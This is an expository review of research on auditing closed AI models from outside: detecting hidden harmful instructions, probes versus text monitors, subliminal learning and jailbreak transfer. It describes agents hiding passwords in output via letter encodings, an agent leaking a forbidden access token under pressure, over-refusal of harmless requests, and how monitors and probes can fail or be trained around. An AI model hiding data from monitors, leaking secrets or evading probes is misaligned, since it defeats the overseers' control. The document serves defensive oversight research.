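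One answer usually contains little evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The gain is clearest in an experiment with number sequences, where hidden prompts told the model to love either owls or trains. A single sequence gave an AUROC of 0.62, or a d′ of 0.43. If the sequences are independent and their scores roughly normal, adding up 30 multiplies d′ by √30, or about 5.5. This predicts an AUROC of 0.95, and Amram found 0.96.

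For the secret desire to harm, likelihoods from 30 answers gave an AUROC of 0.94. When asked directly which of two prompts had produced each answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the Olmo chat model that wrote the answers scored 0.36. The likelihoods evidently contained information that was missing from both chat models' guesses.

The detector also worked across model families. On the same Olmo answers, a Qwen base model reached 0.82. The Qwen chat model reached only 0.61, although Amram gave it the exact hidden prompts, so being a capable chat model did not help and may have been a disadvantage. Amram suggests that base models from different companies are more alike because they learn to predict similar text, while later training makes chat models diverge.

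These scores are limited evidence of intent. The model told to be secretly harmful gave harmful answers no more often than the ordinary one, even when Amram gave it opportunities, so the detector found an instruction and not a plan the model carried out. A vaguer header, saying only that the assistant had a hidden intention, also picked out the owl-loving model, whose prompt contained no secret, so such a header mostly detects that the model had some special prompt.

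The method also depends on having the right hypothesis. When Amram offered six candidate prompts, the Olmo base model chose the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. A developer or attacker might also train an intention into a model instead of putting it in a prompt. Amram cites an earlier study in which audits without internal access largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty that researchers had trained into a model.

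This is good evidence that an outside model can detect the effects of a hidden instruction, but it isn't evidence for the score claim, because Amram did not compare the base model's scores with any measurement of harm in Olmo's hidden states. The base model could be responding to a slight change in style that Olmo doesn't represent as harmful.

### Where a model's own states do better

*MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that seems to favour internal access. An attacker tricks an AI agent into hiding a password in its output, perhaps by spelling it with the first letter of each line. The researchers trained a probe on a model's hidden states as it wrote text with eight encoding methods, then tested the probe on a ninth. Averaged over all nine methods, the probe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.997.

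For comparison, Revankar and colleagues gave the finished responses to the same Qwen model, used it only as a text encoder, and trained a probe on the resulting vectors. The probe's AUROC was 0.903, or 9.4 points lower. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.818. They conclude that the missing signal is in the computation and not in the text.

That conclusion is too strong, because running the original prompt and response through Qwen again would reproduce the states it had while writing, apart from rounding differences. The text encoder received only the response, while Qwen's states also reflected the prompt, including any instruction to encode something.

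The two probes also summarised the states differently. One used the final layer at each token, and the other averaged the last quarter of the layers over the whole response. The 9.4 points therefore reflect both the missing prompt and the different summary. To find out what only the target's states can provide, one would have to give another model the whole transcript and train its probe on the same labels.

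In this study, the probe's direction at the last token of the prompt showed, before any output, whether Qwen would encode the password itself or pass the job to a software tool, with an AUROC of 0.913 on 126 scenarios. In a smaller controlled set, the probe at first seemed to separate the two cases perfectly even before the first layer, which meant that the wording of the prompts revealed the difference. After Revankar and colleagues matched the passwords and last tokens, the AUROC before the first layer fell to chance, but it stayed above 0.96 at every later layer. Qwen therefore had to process the prompt to make this distinction, though another model might be able to make it too.

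The probe also detected encoding more readily than bad intent. On harmless tasks that involved encoding, its false-alarm rate was 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, 19% in Mistral-7B and 100% in Phi-3.5. To imitate this probe, an outside encoder would have to reproduce a different pattern of mistakes for each target model.

### An agent about to give in

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) compared hidden states with text more closely. One agent held a secret, such as an access token for a software system, that its operator had forbidden it to share. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refused several times before giving in. A probe read the first agent's hidden state just before each output. Raghav compared each output that leaked the secret only with other outputs from the same scenario and round.

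| Detector on Qwen3-32B, new episodes | What it reads | Trained on labelled leaks? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Target's hidden state | Yes | 0.98 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Latest message to the target | Yes | 0.96 |
| Jev | Conversation and tool results | No | 0.75 |

Jev is the commercial classifier also used in the harm experiments. Most of the difference between the probe and Jev came from training on labelled leaks, as the word-frequency classifier's results show. If Raghav had compared the probe only with Jev, the hidden states would have looked essential. The probe did have a small, reliable lead of 0.035 in an earlier set of episodes, where Raghav tested each detector on scenarios it had not trained on.

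The results also show little sign of an early plan to leak. The probe scored 0.75 when predicting, one step ahead, whether the agent would leak in its next output, but only 0.53 when predicting whether it would ever leak. In this setting, whether the agent gives in seems to depend mostly on the message or file it has just read, which an outsider can also read.

The probe is better described as a detector of imminent disclosure than of the decision to break a rule. Raghav replayed leaking outputs after changing the rule to permit sharing, and the typical score didn't change. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the rule allowed them. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones, but the permitted ones also involved no pressure from another agent, so the rule may not explain the difference.

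The word-frequency classifier learned from Qwen's own leaks, so it may have picked up something specific to Qwen. To check, one could replay the same conversations to a second model and compute the disagreement statistic for the two models' classifiers. Without that test, the 0.96 result is evidence that text can predict leaks in these scenarios, but not that the text shows how Qwen differs from other models.

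### Subliminal learning

A model's output can also carry information that closely related models pick up far more readily than other models do. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A "teacher" model is given a prompt telling it to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal, though it has never seen the teacher's prompt.

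In the original experiments, this worked mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation was that the two models start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two changes is

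Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument does not apply to it.

When the preference comes from a prompt, the teacher's weights don't change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to a copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned reproduced much of the preference.

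A vector for loving cats can make a model more likely to talk about cats, which any model could recognise, and can also shift its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering OLMo with its own vectors for ten traits. The vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same traits.

Later work shows that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with many small models. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group, and the typical gain among those students.

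| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen model trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions could pick up some of the teacher's skill at counting letters, while a Nemotron student gained essentially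 nothing.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded when the student's system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when training all the weights. They also found that sharing the teacher's base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers.

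Some of the signal also lies in how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Anyone can count these frequencies, but a model will develop the preference only if it links the numbers to cats in the same way as the teacher.

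A model seems to need less in common with another model to detect its trait than to acquire it. Students that Amram fine-tuned on the secretly harmful Olmo's answers became no more harmful than control students, but the base model could still tell the two groups apart from 30 answers, with an AUROC of 0.94. A weak signal that two models share can add up over many answers, even if it is too weak to change a student's behaviour.

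### Words, computation and shared origin

The different results make more sense if we ask what an outsider would need to make the same prediction. For Raghav's leaks, she would mainly need labels, because the words of the latest message are nearly enough to make the prediction. The clearest sign of such a case is that a simple text classifier performs almost as well as the probe. A better encoder, or even the target's hidden states, would then add little.

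Remembered facts are different, because labels for some facts are of limited help with others. Here the outside encoder lacks information that is in the target's computation. The best sign of this is a self-probe that still beats the outside encoder on the disagreement set after the encoder has had the same text and labels. *MIRAGE* did not give the outside encoder the same text, so its 9.4-point gap can't show how much of the signal was private to the target.

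Whether an outside model can detect subliminal traits depends on how closely it is related to the target. General ability is a poor guide, since GPT-4.1 missed a hidden instruction that a 7-billion-parameter base model detected. One can recognise such cases by repeating the test with several outside models and checking whether performance falls as they become less similar to the target.

The auditor embedded only the users' requests. That was sensible for predicting refusals, but it would reveal nothing about a secret instruction that the closed model follows in every conversation. To find one, she would have to examine the model's replies. The best outside model for that would probably be the closed model's own base version, which she is unlikely to get. She might still detect the instruction with an open base model from another company if she could guess roughly what the instruction was.

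## What attacks prepared on substitute models show

Like the auditor, attackers often can't see inside the target model. Some prepare an input that causes a failure in a *surrogate model*, one they can inspect, and then send the same input to the target. If the target also fails, the input has *transferred*. Frequent transfer suggests that the two models have something in common, but it is much less clear that they share a representation of harm.

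*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial examples as inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a model answer wrongly. Researchers first studied how these examples transfer between models in image classifiers. In the mid-2010s, they found that an image altered to fool one classifier often fooled others, even those with a different architecture.

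### Shared fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why these attacks also work on other models. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see and that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Two classifiers trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses them for one will often reverse them for the other.

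To test this, they altered photos slightly so that a classifier put each one in the wrong category, and then labelled the photos with those wrong categories. To a person, every label in the resulting dataset looks wrong. But a new classifier trained on this dataset did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photos. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the categories in ordinary photos.

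This explains only some failures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ten categories, and the new classifier got 62% of ordinary photos right. They then made altered photos that fooled one network but not others differing only in their random seeds. A classifier trained on those photos got only 11% right, about the same as guessing. These alterations were also easier to undo. After random flips, crops and colour changes, 86% of the photos returned to their original category, while 95% of ordinary altered photos kept the false one.

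Crawford and colleagues use the term "bugs" for failures that do not transfer to other models, meaning blind spots in one network's weights. An input that fools only one model may exploit such a bug, so an attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence that two models represent their data differently.

The patterns two models share also depend on how they learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images containing only the fragile patterns of an ordinary classifier. They used these images to train an encoder with contrastive learning, the method behind most embedding models. The encoder reached 43% of the accuracy it had when trained on normal images, compared with 79% when trained on images containing only the patterns that survive small changes. Images altered to mislead one model also had little effect on models trained by other methods.

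This is a reason to doubt that an embedding model shares a chat model's fragile patterns, but Li and colleagues studied images and trained their encoders from scratch. A text embedding model usually starts as a language model, and a shared starting point may matter a lot. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, but that its importance varied with the type of attack. The degree to which two models share weaknesses therefore depends on the attack.

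Making models more robust can make their remaining weaknesses more alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that altered images could transfer better between two robustness-trained classifiers with different architectures than between a robust and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that this happens because robustness training moves classifiers towards general, meaningful parts of an image that many models rely on. If the same is true of chat models, shared failures may become more common as developers train against attacks.

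### One function, two representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple mathematical argument to separate sharing a function from sharing a representation. Suppose Model A turns an input x into a hidden state h_A(x) and produces an output by taking its inner product with a vector w_A. Model B represents the same input through an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its output vector to compensate:

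h_B(x) = Q⁻¹ h_A(x)  and  w_B = Qᵀ w_A

The two outputs are always equal, because Q and its inverse cancel:

w_B · h_B(x) = w_A · Q Q⁻¹ h_A(x) = w_A · h_A(x)

This holds for every input, including altered ones. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally, however different the hidden states are.

Now suppose we leave the input alone and add the same vector d to both hidden states. Model A's output changes by w_A · d, while Model B's changes by

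w_B · d = w_A · (Q d)

The two effects are equal only if Q happens to leave the part of d that matters for the output unchanged.

The two-number models from the earlier probe-transfer example show the difference. Model A scores harm with (3, 1) and Model B with (3, 10), but each request gets the same score from both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (6, 3), score 21 | (−3, 3), score 21 |
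| After a change to the request's wording | (1, 2), score 5 | (−5, 2), score 5 |
| After adding (−3, 1) to the original hidden state | (3, 4), score 13 | (−6, 4), score 22 |

The new wording lowers both scores by 16. The change to the hidden state lowers Model A's score by 8 but raises Model B's by 1.

Gupta and colleagues also worked out how much of the effect carries over if Q is a random rotation. For a given length, the change with the largest effect on Model A points along w_A. The share of its effect that reaches Model B is the cosine of the angle between w_A and Q w_A. Random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so this share is tiny. If the hidden states have H numbers, its average size is about

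√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, roughly 1.2% of the effect carries over, and half the time it goes the wrong way. According to the paper's bound, the chance that 10% or more carries over in either direction is less than one in 300 million. So a steering vector has to go through a map before it can work in another model.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a random rotation. But the first half of the argument doesn't depend on rotations, or even on Q being a matrix. Two models that compute the same function will fail on the same inputs, no matter how they compute it. So we can't tell from transferred inputs whether two models have similar representations or only similar behaviour.

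### When changes to hidden states carry over

Experiments with image classifiers fit this account. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture and data, differing only in random seed. Images altered to fool one network fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to one network's hidden states worked just as well on that network as altered images did, but rarely affected the others. The exception was the first layer, where changes occasionally carried over, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

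The results for language models were similar. Changes to the vectors that one model processes mostly had no effect on independently developed models with hidden states of the same size. But they carried over consistently among 13 versions of a small Llama model (the original and copies fine-tuned on three datasets).

The similarity scores help explain why. Hidden states for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between any two of the 13 versions, but below 0.05 between independently developed models. Yet some independent pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99, about the same as the fine-tuned versions. CKA ignores rotations, so it can't show whether a vector from one model will mean anything in another. Gupta and colleagues regard aligned hidden states as one sufficient condition for this kind of transfer and leave open whether there are others. Their attacks on language models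 also varied a lot from run to run, which limits what the failures prove.

Gupta and colleagues set out to explain why altered text can transfer between models that process both text and images, when two studies from 2024 had found that altered images did not. In many of these models, an image reaches the language model through an adapter that each developer trains separately. The researchers found that no two models had similar vectors just after the adapter, and they argue that altering an image therefore works like changing a hidden state.

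This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Images are inputs too, so altered images would transfer between models that computed the same function. Their failure to transfer means the models respond differently to altered images, even if they describe ordinary photos in much the same way. An auditor who compares two models only on ordinary requests could miss the same kind of difference.

### Does similarity predict shared weaknesses?

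*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that open models with more similar representations of harmless prompts tended to share more weaknesses, although some dissimilar pairs shared them too.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 open models and tested how often inputs prepared on one model got harmful answers from another. The rank correlation between CKA and this transfer rate was 0.91 among models from the same family but −0.34 among models from different families, where three other similarity measures gave correlations between −0.30 and −0.69. If shared representations were the main cause of shared weaknesses, we would expect a positive correlation in both groups.

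Even the 0.91 correlation is hard to interpret. It comes from 26 pairs of models, of which 15 are within the Mistral family, where CKA rounds to 1.00, and 10 are in a Llama group, where CKA is somewhat lower. Some Mistral models failed often whichever model the inputs came from, while Llama-3 resisted nearly everything. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect the difference in vulnerability between the two families rather than an effect of similarity within either.

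Similarity seems to have mattered little for Mistral-7B. The model gave harmful answers to 39% of the inputs prepared on Starling, a close relative whose RSA with Mistral on harmful prompts was 0.95, and to 41% of those prepared on Llama-2, whose RSA with Mistral was only 0.11.

Similarity scores such as CKA are also the same in both directions, but transfer often isn't. Inputs prepared on Hermes-2, another Mistral relative, worked on two related models 58% and 75% of the time, but inputs prepared on those two worked on Hermes-2 only 11% and 13% of the time. Wertheizer and colleagues left Hermes-2 out of the main correlation because of this asymmetry. Including it lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.78.

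They also tried to test the cause directly by training Mistral to represent harmful prompts less like another model does, to refuse those prompts, and to keep its normal behaviour on harmless ones. The transfer rate fell from 36% to about 1%. But it fell to zero when they removed the part of the training that reduced similarity, even though that version was more similar to the other model on harmful prompts, with a CKA of 0.58 compared with 0.28 for the version they chose.

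Reducing similarity did help in another way, by limiting how often the model refused borderline but harmless requests. Such refusals rose by 32 percentage points without it and by 4 with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the full method is a useful defence, but weak evidence that shared representations cause transfer.

Wang and colleagues give another reason to be careful with raw transfer rates. A large enough change can damage an image so badly that many classifiers get it wrong, even if they share no particular weakness. To reduce this problem, they used smaller changes and counted only images that every system had classified correctly beforehand. They also divided the transfer rate by the success rate of attacks prepared on the target itself. This matters because a robust target can have a low transfer rate even if it shares most of its few weaknesses with the surrogate.

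### What a shared failure says about harm

Suppose the developer gives our auditor 200 reworded harmful requests that the closed model wrongly answered, and a harm classifier built on her embedding model rates 150 of them harmless. This could look like evidence that the two models have the same blind spot.

She first needs to run her classifier on reworded requests that the closed model *refused*. If it also rates 150 of 200 of these harmless, its mistakes are unrelated to the closed model's. The rewording may make harm harder to detect in general, as persuasive framing did for Llama Guard 3.

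Suppose instead that her classifier misses only 40 of the refused requests. Its mistakes then tend to fall on the same requests as the closed model's, which is evidence that both respond to some of the same features of the text. She still wouldn't know whether the closed model had represented the 150 requests as harmless. The rewording might have weakened only its refusal signal, as some jailbreaks did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In that case, her classifier failed because it didn't detect the harm, while the closed model failed despite detecting it. Her classifier's low scores would then mispredict the closed model's internal harm scores on the requests where the two seemed to agree.

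Transferred failures are therefore some evidence for the decision claim, because they show that two systems respond alike to unusual inputs, on which models can differ more than on ordinary ones. They are much weaker evidence for the score claim, because an embedding model and a chat model could share many failures without the embedding model containing anything like the chat model's concept of harm.

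A change to hidden states that worked in both models without any mapping would be better evidence of a shared representation, but testing this requires access to the target. So far, such changes have worked in both models mainly when the two had a common ancestor. EmbeddingGemma 2 shares an ancestor with a Gemma 4 chat model, but it is not known whether their hidden states are still aligned. The Llama versions that stayed aligned had at most 800 steps of fine-tuning, and turning a language model into an embedding model changes it much more.

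## What an overseer can learn without access to internals

An auditor with black-box access can still collect as much of the closed model's text as she can afford and run any open model on that text.

### Placing a closed model among others

One option is to ask the closed model and several open ones the same questions and compare their answers. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, analysed a method for doing this. Each model answers each of m questions r times. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, and the average of the r vectors represents the model's typical answer to that question. Stacking the averages for all the questions gives one matrix X̄ per model, and the distance between Models A and B is

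D(A, B) = ‖X̄_A − X̄_B‖ / m

*Multidimensional scaling* then gives each model a point z on a map with few dimensions. It chooses the points that minimise

Σ (‖z_A − z_B‖ − D(A, B))²

over all pairs of models, so models that answer alike end up close together. Unlike the auditor's embeddings of requests, this map would change if the developer retrained the closed model to answer differently.

Models usually vary their answers, which makes them look further apart than they are. If v_A and v_B are the variances of the two models' embedded answers, then on average, for one question,

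measured squared distance = true squared distance + (v_A + v_B) / r

Suppose both variances are 0.3 and the true squared distance is 0.04. With one answer from each model, the measured squared distance averages 0.64, compared with 0.60 for two identical models. With 50 answers from each, the averages are 0.052 and 0.012, which are easy to tell apart.

Acharyya and colleagues proved that, for a subsequence of values of r, the estimated map approaches the one based on the true averages as r grows, apart from rotations and shifts. The number of questions can grow too, provided that the average variance per question, divided by r, goes to zero. However, the formula divides by m, and text embeddings usually have a fixed length, so every distance shrinks towards zero as the auditor adds questions. Dividing by √m avoids this, and the same condition is still sufficient.

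The theorem doesn't specify how many answers the overseer needs. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) points out that sampling costs rise so steeply that the large-sample case is unrealistic. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) instead used more questions, with one answer to each. In the experiments by Acharyya and colleagues, adding questions also seemed to help more than repeating them at the same cost.

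Those experiments were an easy case. The 50 "models" were all LLaMA-3-8B-Chat, each with a different sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher placed before the question, and all 174 questions were about Fisher. The researchers had no true map to check against, so they used the map from their largest sample. The method separated versions of one model that had been given different information, but the experiments didn't test how well it compares chat models from different companies.

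The choice of questions matters at least as much as the sample size. Two models can give the same answers about Fisher and opposite answers about explosives. Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If the closed model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, and that answer is at distance 1 from its usual one, its average moves by only 0.01. That is a squared distance of 0.0001, which is far below the noise even with 50 answers.

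A nearby open model is therefore a reasonable guide to the closed model's typical answers to questions like these, but a much weaker guide to the closed model's hidden states, because models can compute the same function with different representations.

### Which inputs shaped a reply

Outside models can also help an overseer learn which inputs affected a single reply. An AI agent's prompt may contain, for example, a user's request, a web page and several old emails. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses how much attention a model gives each input to estimate which of them affected what the agent did.

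Sightline runs a model once over the recorded prompt and output. For every attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer), it records the mean and maximum attention from the output positions to each input, and that input's share of the head's attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per input. A logistic regression trained on labelled calls then predicts whether the output used the input.

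The training is necessary because the amount of attention an input gets doesn't reliably show how much it affects the output. Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention paid to that input. But a head can attend strongly to an input without passing on anything that matters, and an input that gets little attention can still determine the output.

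When the model that produced the output is closed, an open model rereads the call instead. To test this, Xu and colleagues treated each of four small open models as closed in turn and had the other three read its calls. The calls came from 2,103 groups of related software repositories that they had not used for training. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for used and unused inputs. Labelling every input as used would score about 47.

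| Model that reads the call | Qwen's calls | Granite's calls | Gemma's calls | Nemotron's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

An outside reader scored 0.4 points lower on average than the model that wrote the output, with differences ranging from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. On the other models' calls, Qwen scored 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than a method that looks for the longest string shared by the input and the output, so it was doing more than spotting copied text. Asking Qwen directly whether the output reflected an input gave a score of only about 50.

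Like the AUROCs for detecting harm, these figures measure accuracy against labels, not agreement between two readers. Three large language models assigned the labels by judging whether the output *visibly* reflected the input, which is a property of the text. This probably explains why every other transformer did better on Nemotron's calls than Nemotron itself, which has only 4 attention layers out of 42.

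Sightline is therefore good evidence for the text claim. An auditor could use it to find replies that a web page influenced more than the user did. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and the auditor would need the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. Xu and colleagues can also set the threshold so that Sightline misses about 1% of the inputs that were used, but they measured that miss rate only for models reading their own calls.

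### Scoring text with another model's probabilities

A surrogate can also estimate how predictable a closed model's text is. In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built NeuroStat, a detector of AI-written text that runs each text through a small open model and uses its token probabilities and hidden states. They trained it on 500 pairs of human-written texts and machine-polished versions, then tested it on texts that six larger models had rewritten, often in ways meant to avoid detection.

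| Model that rewrote the text | Access | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.827 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Closed | 0.841 |
| GLM-5.0 | Open | 0.862 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 0.865 |

Li and colleagues describe the gap between open and closed models as only 3 to 7 AUROC points, though the individual differences in the table run from about 2 to 7. The gap shows that text from these four closed models was somewhat harder to detect. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a detector loses without a closed model's own probabilities, because the same surrogate, Qwen2-0.5B, scored all six models' texts and the detector never had any of their own probabilities. Measuring that loss would require scoring GLM's texts with GLM's own probabilities and comparing the results.

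The result is still encouraging, because a model with half a billion parameters detected a signal in text from much larger models. Li and colleagues argue that this works because the surrogate only has to judge how well a competent language model would predict the text, not reproduce the generator's probabilities. Amram's base models detected hidden instructions in a similar way.

### Probes and text monitors on accuracy, timing and cost

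In *When Do Model Internals Help*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) examined how much an overseer loses by reading replies instead of hidden states, using replies that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave to jailbreak prompts. They trained four probes on the model's hidden states with 20,000 labelled examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter text monitor on the same data. They also tested Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier that can check a reply as the model writes it.

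The table leaves out the two weaker probes. The rolling probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. The first results column covers complete replies, and the next three cover monitoring during writing.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful replies caught | Typical point of first alarm | False alarms on safe replies | Extra operations per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
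| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 91% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% | 2.3 million |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91% | 14% | 1.7% | 4.5 million |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 58% | 16% | 16.3% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95% | 3% | 5.8% | 3.4 trillion |

Both text monitors were slightly more accurate than the probes on complete replies, and Qwen3Guard also gave the earliest warnings. Guan and colleagues did not record where the harm began, so an early warning did not necessarily come before it. The probes' main advantage was that they needed little extra computation, because they use hidden states the model already produces as it writes its reply. The rolling probe needed about 750,000 times less extra computation than Qwen3Guard.

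An outsider doesn't save computation this way. Guan and colleagues also fed replies from two smaller models through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and applied the same probes. The rolling probe's AUROC was 0.962 on one model's replies and 0.887 on the other's, while the averaging probe's fell to 0.844 and 0.784. Text monitors had the highest AUROC on both. By the study's formula, rereading a conversation with the large model takes roughly eight times as much computation as running Qwen3Guard.

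Rereading can still be useful for oversight. Guan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had partly worn off after further fine-tuning on ordinary data. Jailbreaks worked on it 50% of the time. Blocking the replies that the rolling probe flagged when the larger model reread them reduced this to 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11% to 12%. In a separate test on a smaller model, text monitors worked about as well as the probe for deciding which replies to block.

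In another experiment, the model's written reasoning was more useful than its hidden states for predicting harmful replies. A "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, answered some requests harmfully on one attempt and safely on another. Text monitors given only the request performed at chance when predicting which attempts would be harmful. When they were also given the reasoning, but not the reply, their AUROC on attempts at the *same* request was 0.71 to 0.80. The best probe on the hidden states of the larger model, which had processed the same reasoning, reached 0.61. An auditor who can get only one kind of extra access should probably ask for the reasoning.

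### From detection rates to flagged conversations

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 conversations, 1% of them harmful, and her monitor flags 33% of the harmful conversations and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 446 | 479 |
| Not flagged | 67 | 9,454 | 9,521 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 7% of her flags are correct, and she misses two-thirds of the harmful conversations. These rates are roughly those of the embedding classifier that Mishra and colleagues tested on deliberately hard requests, all with misleading wording. She should do better on everyday traffic. But people who want to misuse a model have a reason to word their requests misleadingly, so the hard test may be a fair guide to the conversations she most wants to catch.

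The monitor still saves her time. If she reads the 479 flagged conversations, she will find 33 harmful ones, compared with about five in 479 chosen at random. She should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, because otherwise she will learn nothing about the 67 harmful ones the monitor missed. A sample of 500 would contain three or four of them.

Estimating how common harm is from the flags alone is much riskier. In principle she can correct for the monitor's errors:

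share harmful = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here, that is (0.0479 − 0.045) / (0.33 − 0.045), or about 1%, which is right. But if she believes the false-alarm rate is 4% when it is really 4.5%, the formula gives 2.7%. Errors much larger than this are common. When Guan and colleagues set the averaging probe's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a small calibration set, the false-alarm rate on the test set was 19%.

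### How much access an audit needs

Many researchers think that studying transcripts, however cleverly, cannot replace access to a model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for this view. A model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try, and they may never find a jailbreak or a hidden trigger. An audit's results also depend on which questions the auditors choose. A developer who knows the questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

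Another of their objections applies to the auditor's refusal labels. With black-box access, she can't study the parts of a system separately, and a closed chat service may have filters that check messages before and after the model sees them. If a filter produced the refusals, her probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has learned to predict the filter. She could learn nothing from it about how the model represents harm, or even how the model decides whether to refuse.

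White-box access allows stronger attacks, direct study of a model's mechanisms, and fine-tuning to bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also argue for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. Such access would settle the question about filters without revealing any hidden states.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives several arguments for black-box audits. They test the system that people use, work with any architecture, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer risks than audits with deeper access. But the paper presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when auditors need more. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

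Outside models also make an auditor less dependent on the developer. She can choose her own encoder, publish it, and run it without the developer's help. With a probe on the target's hidden states, she has to trust that the developer ran the right model and reported the scores honestly. A developer could also train a model, deliberately or by accident, so that a known probe stops working. An encoder that the developer doesn't control avoids this problem, although the developer could still train the model to produce text that the encoder misjudges.

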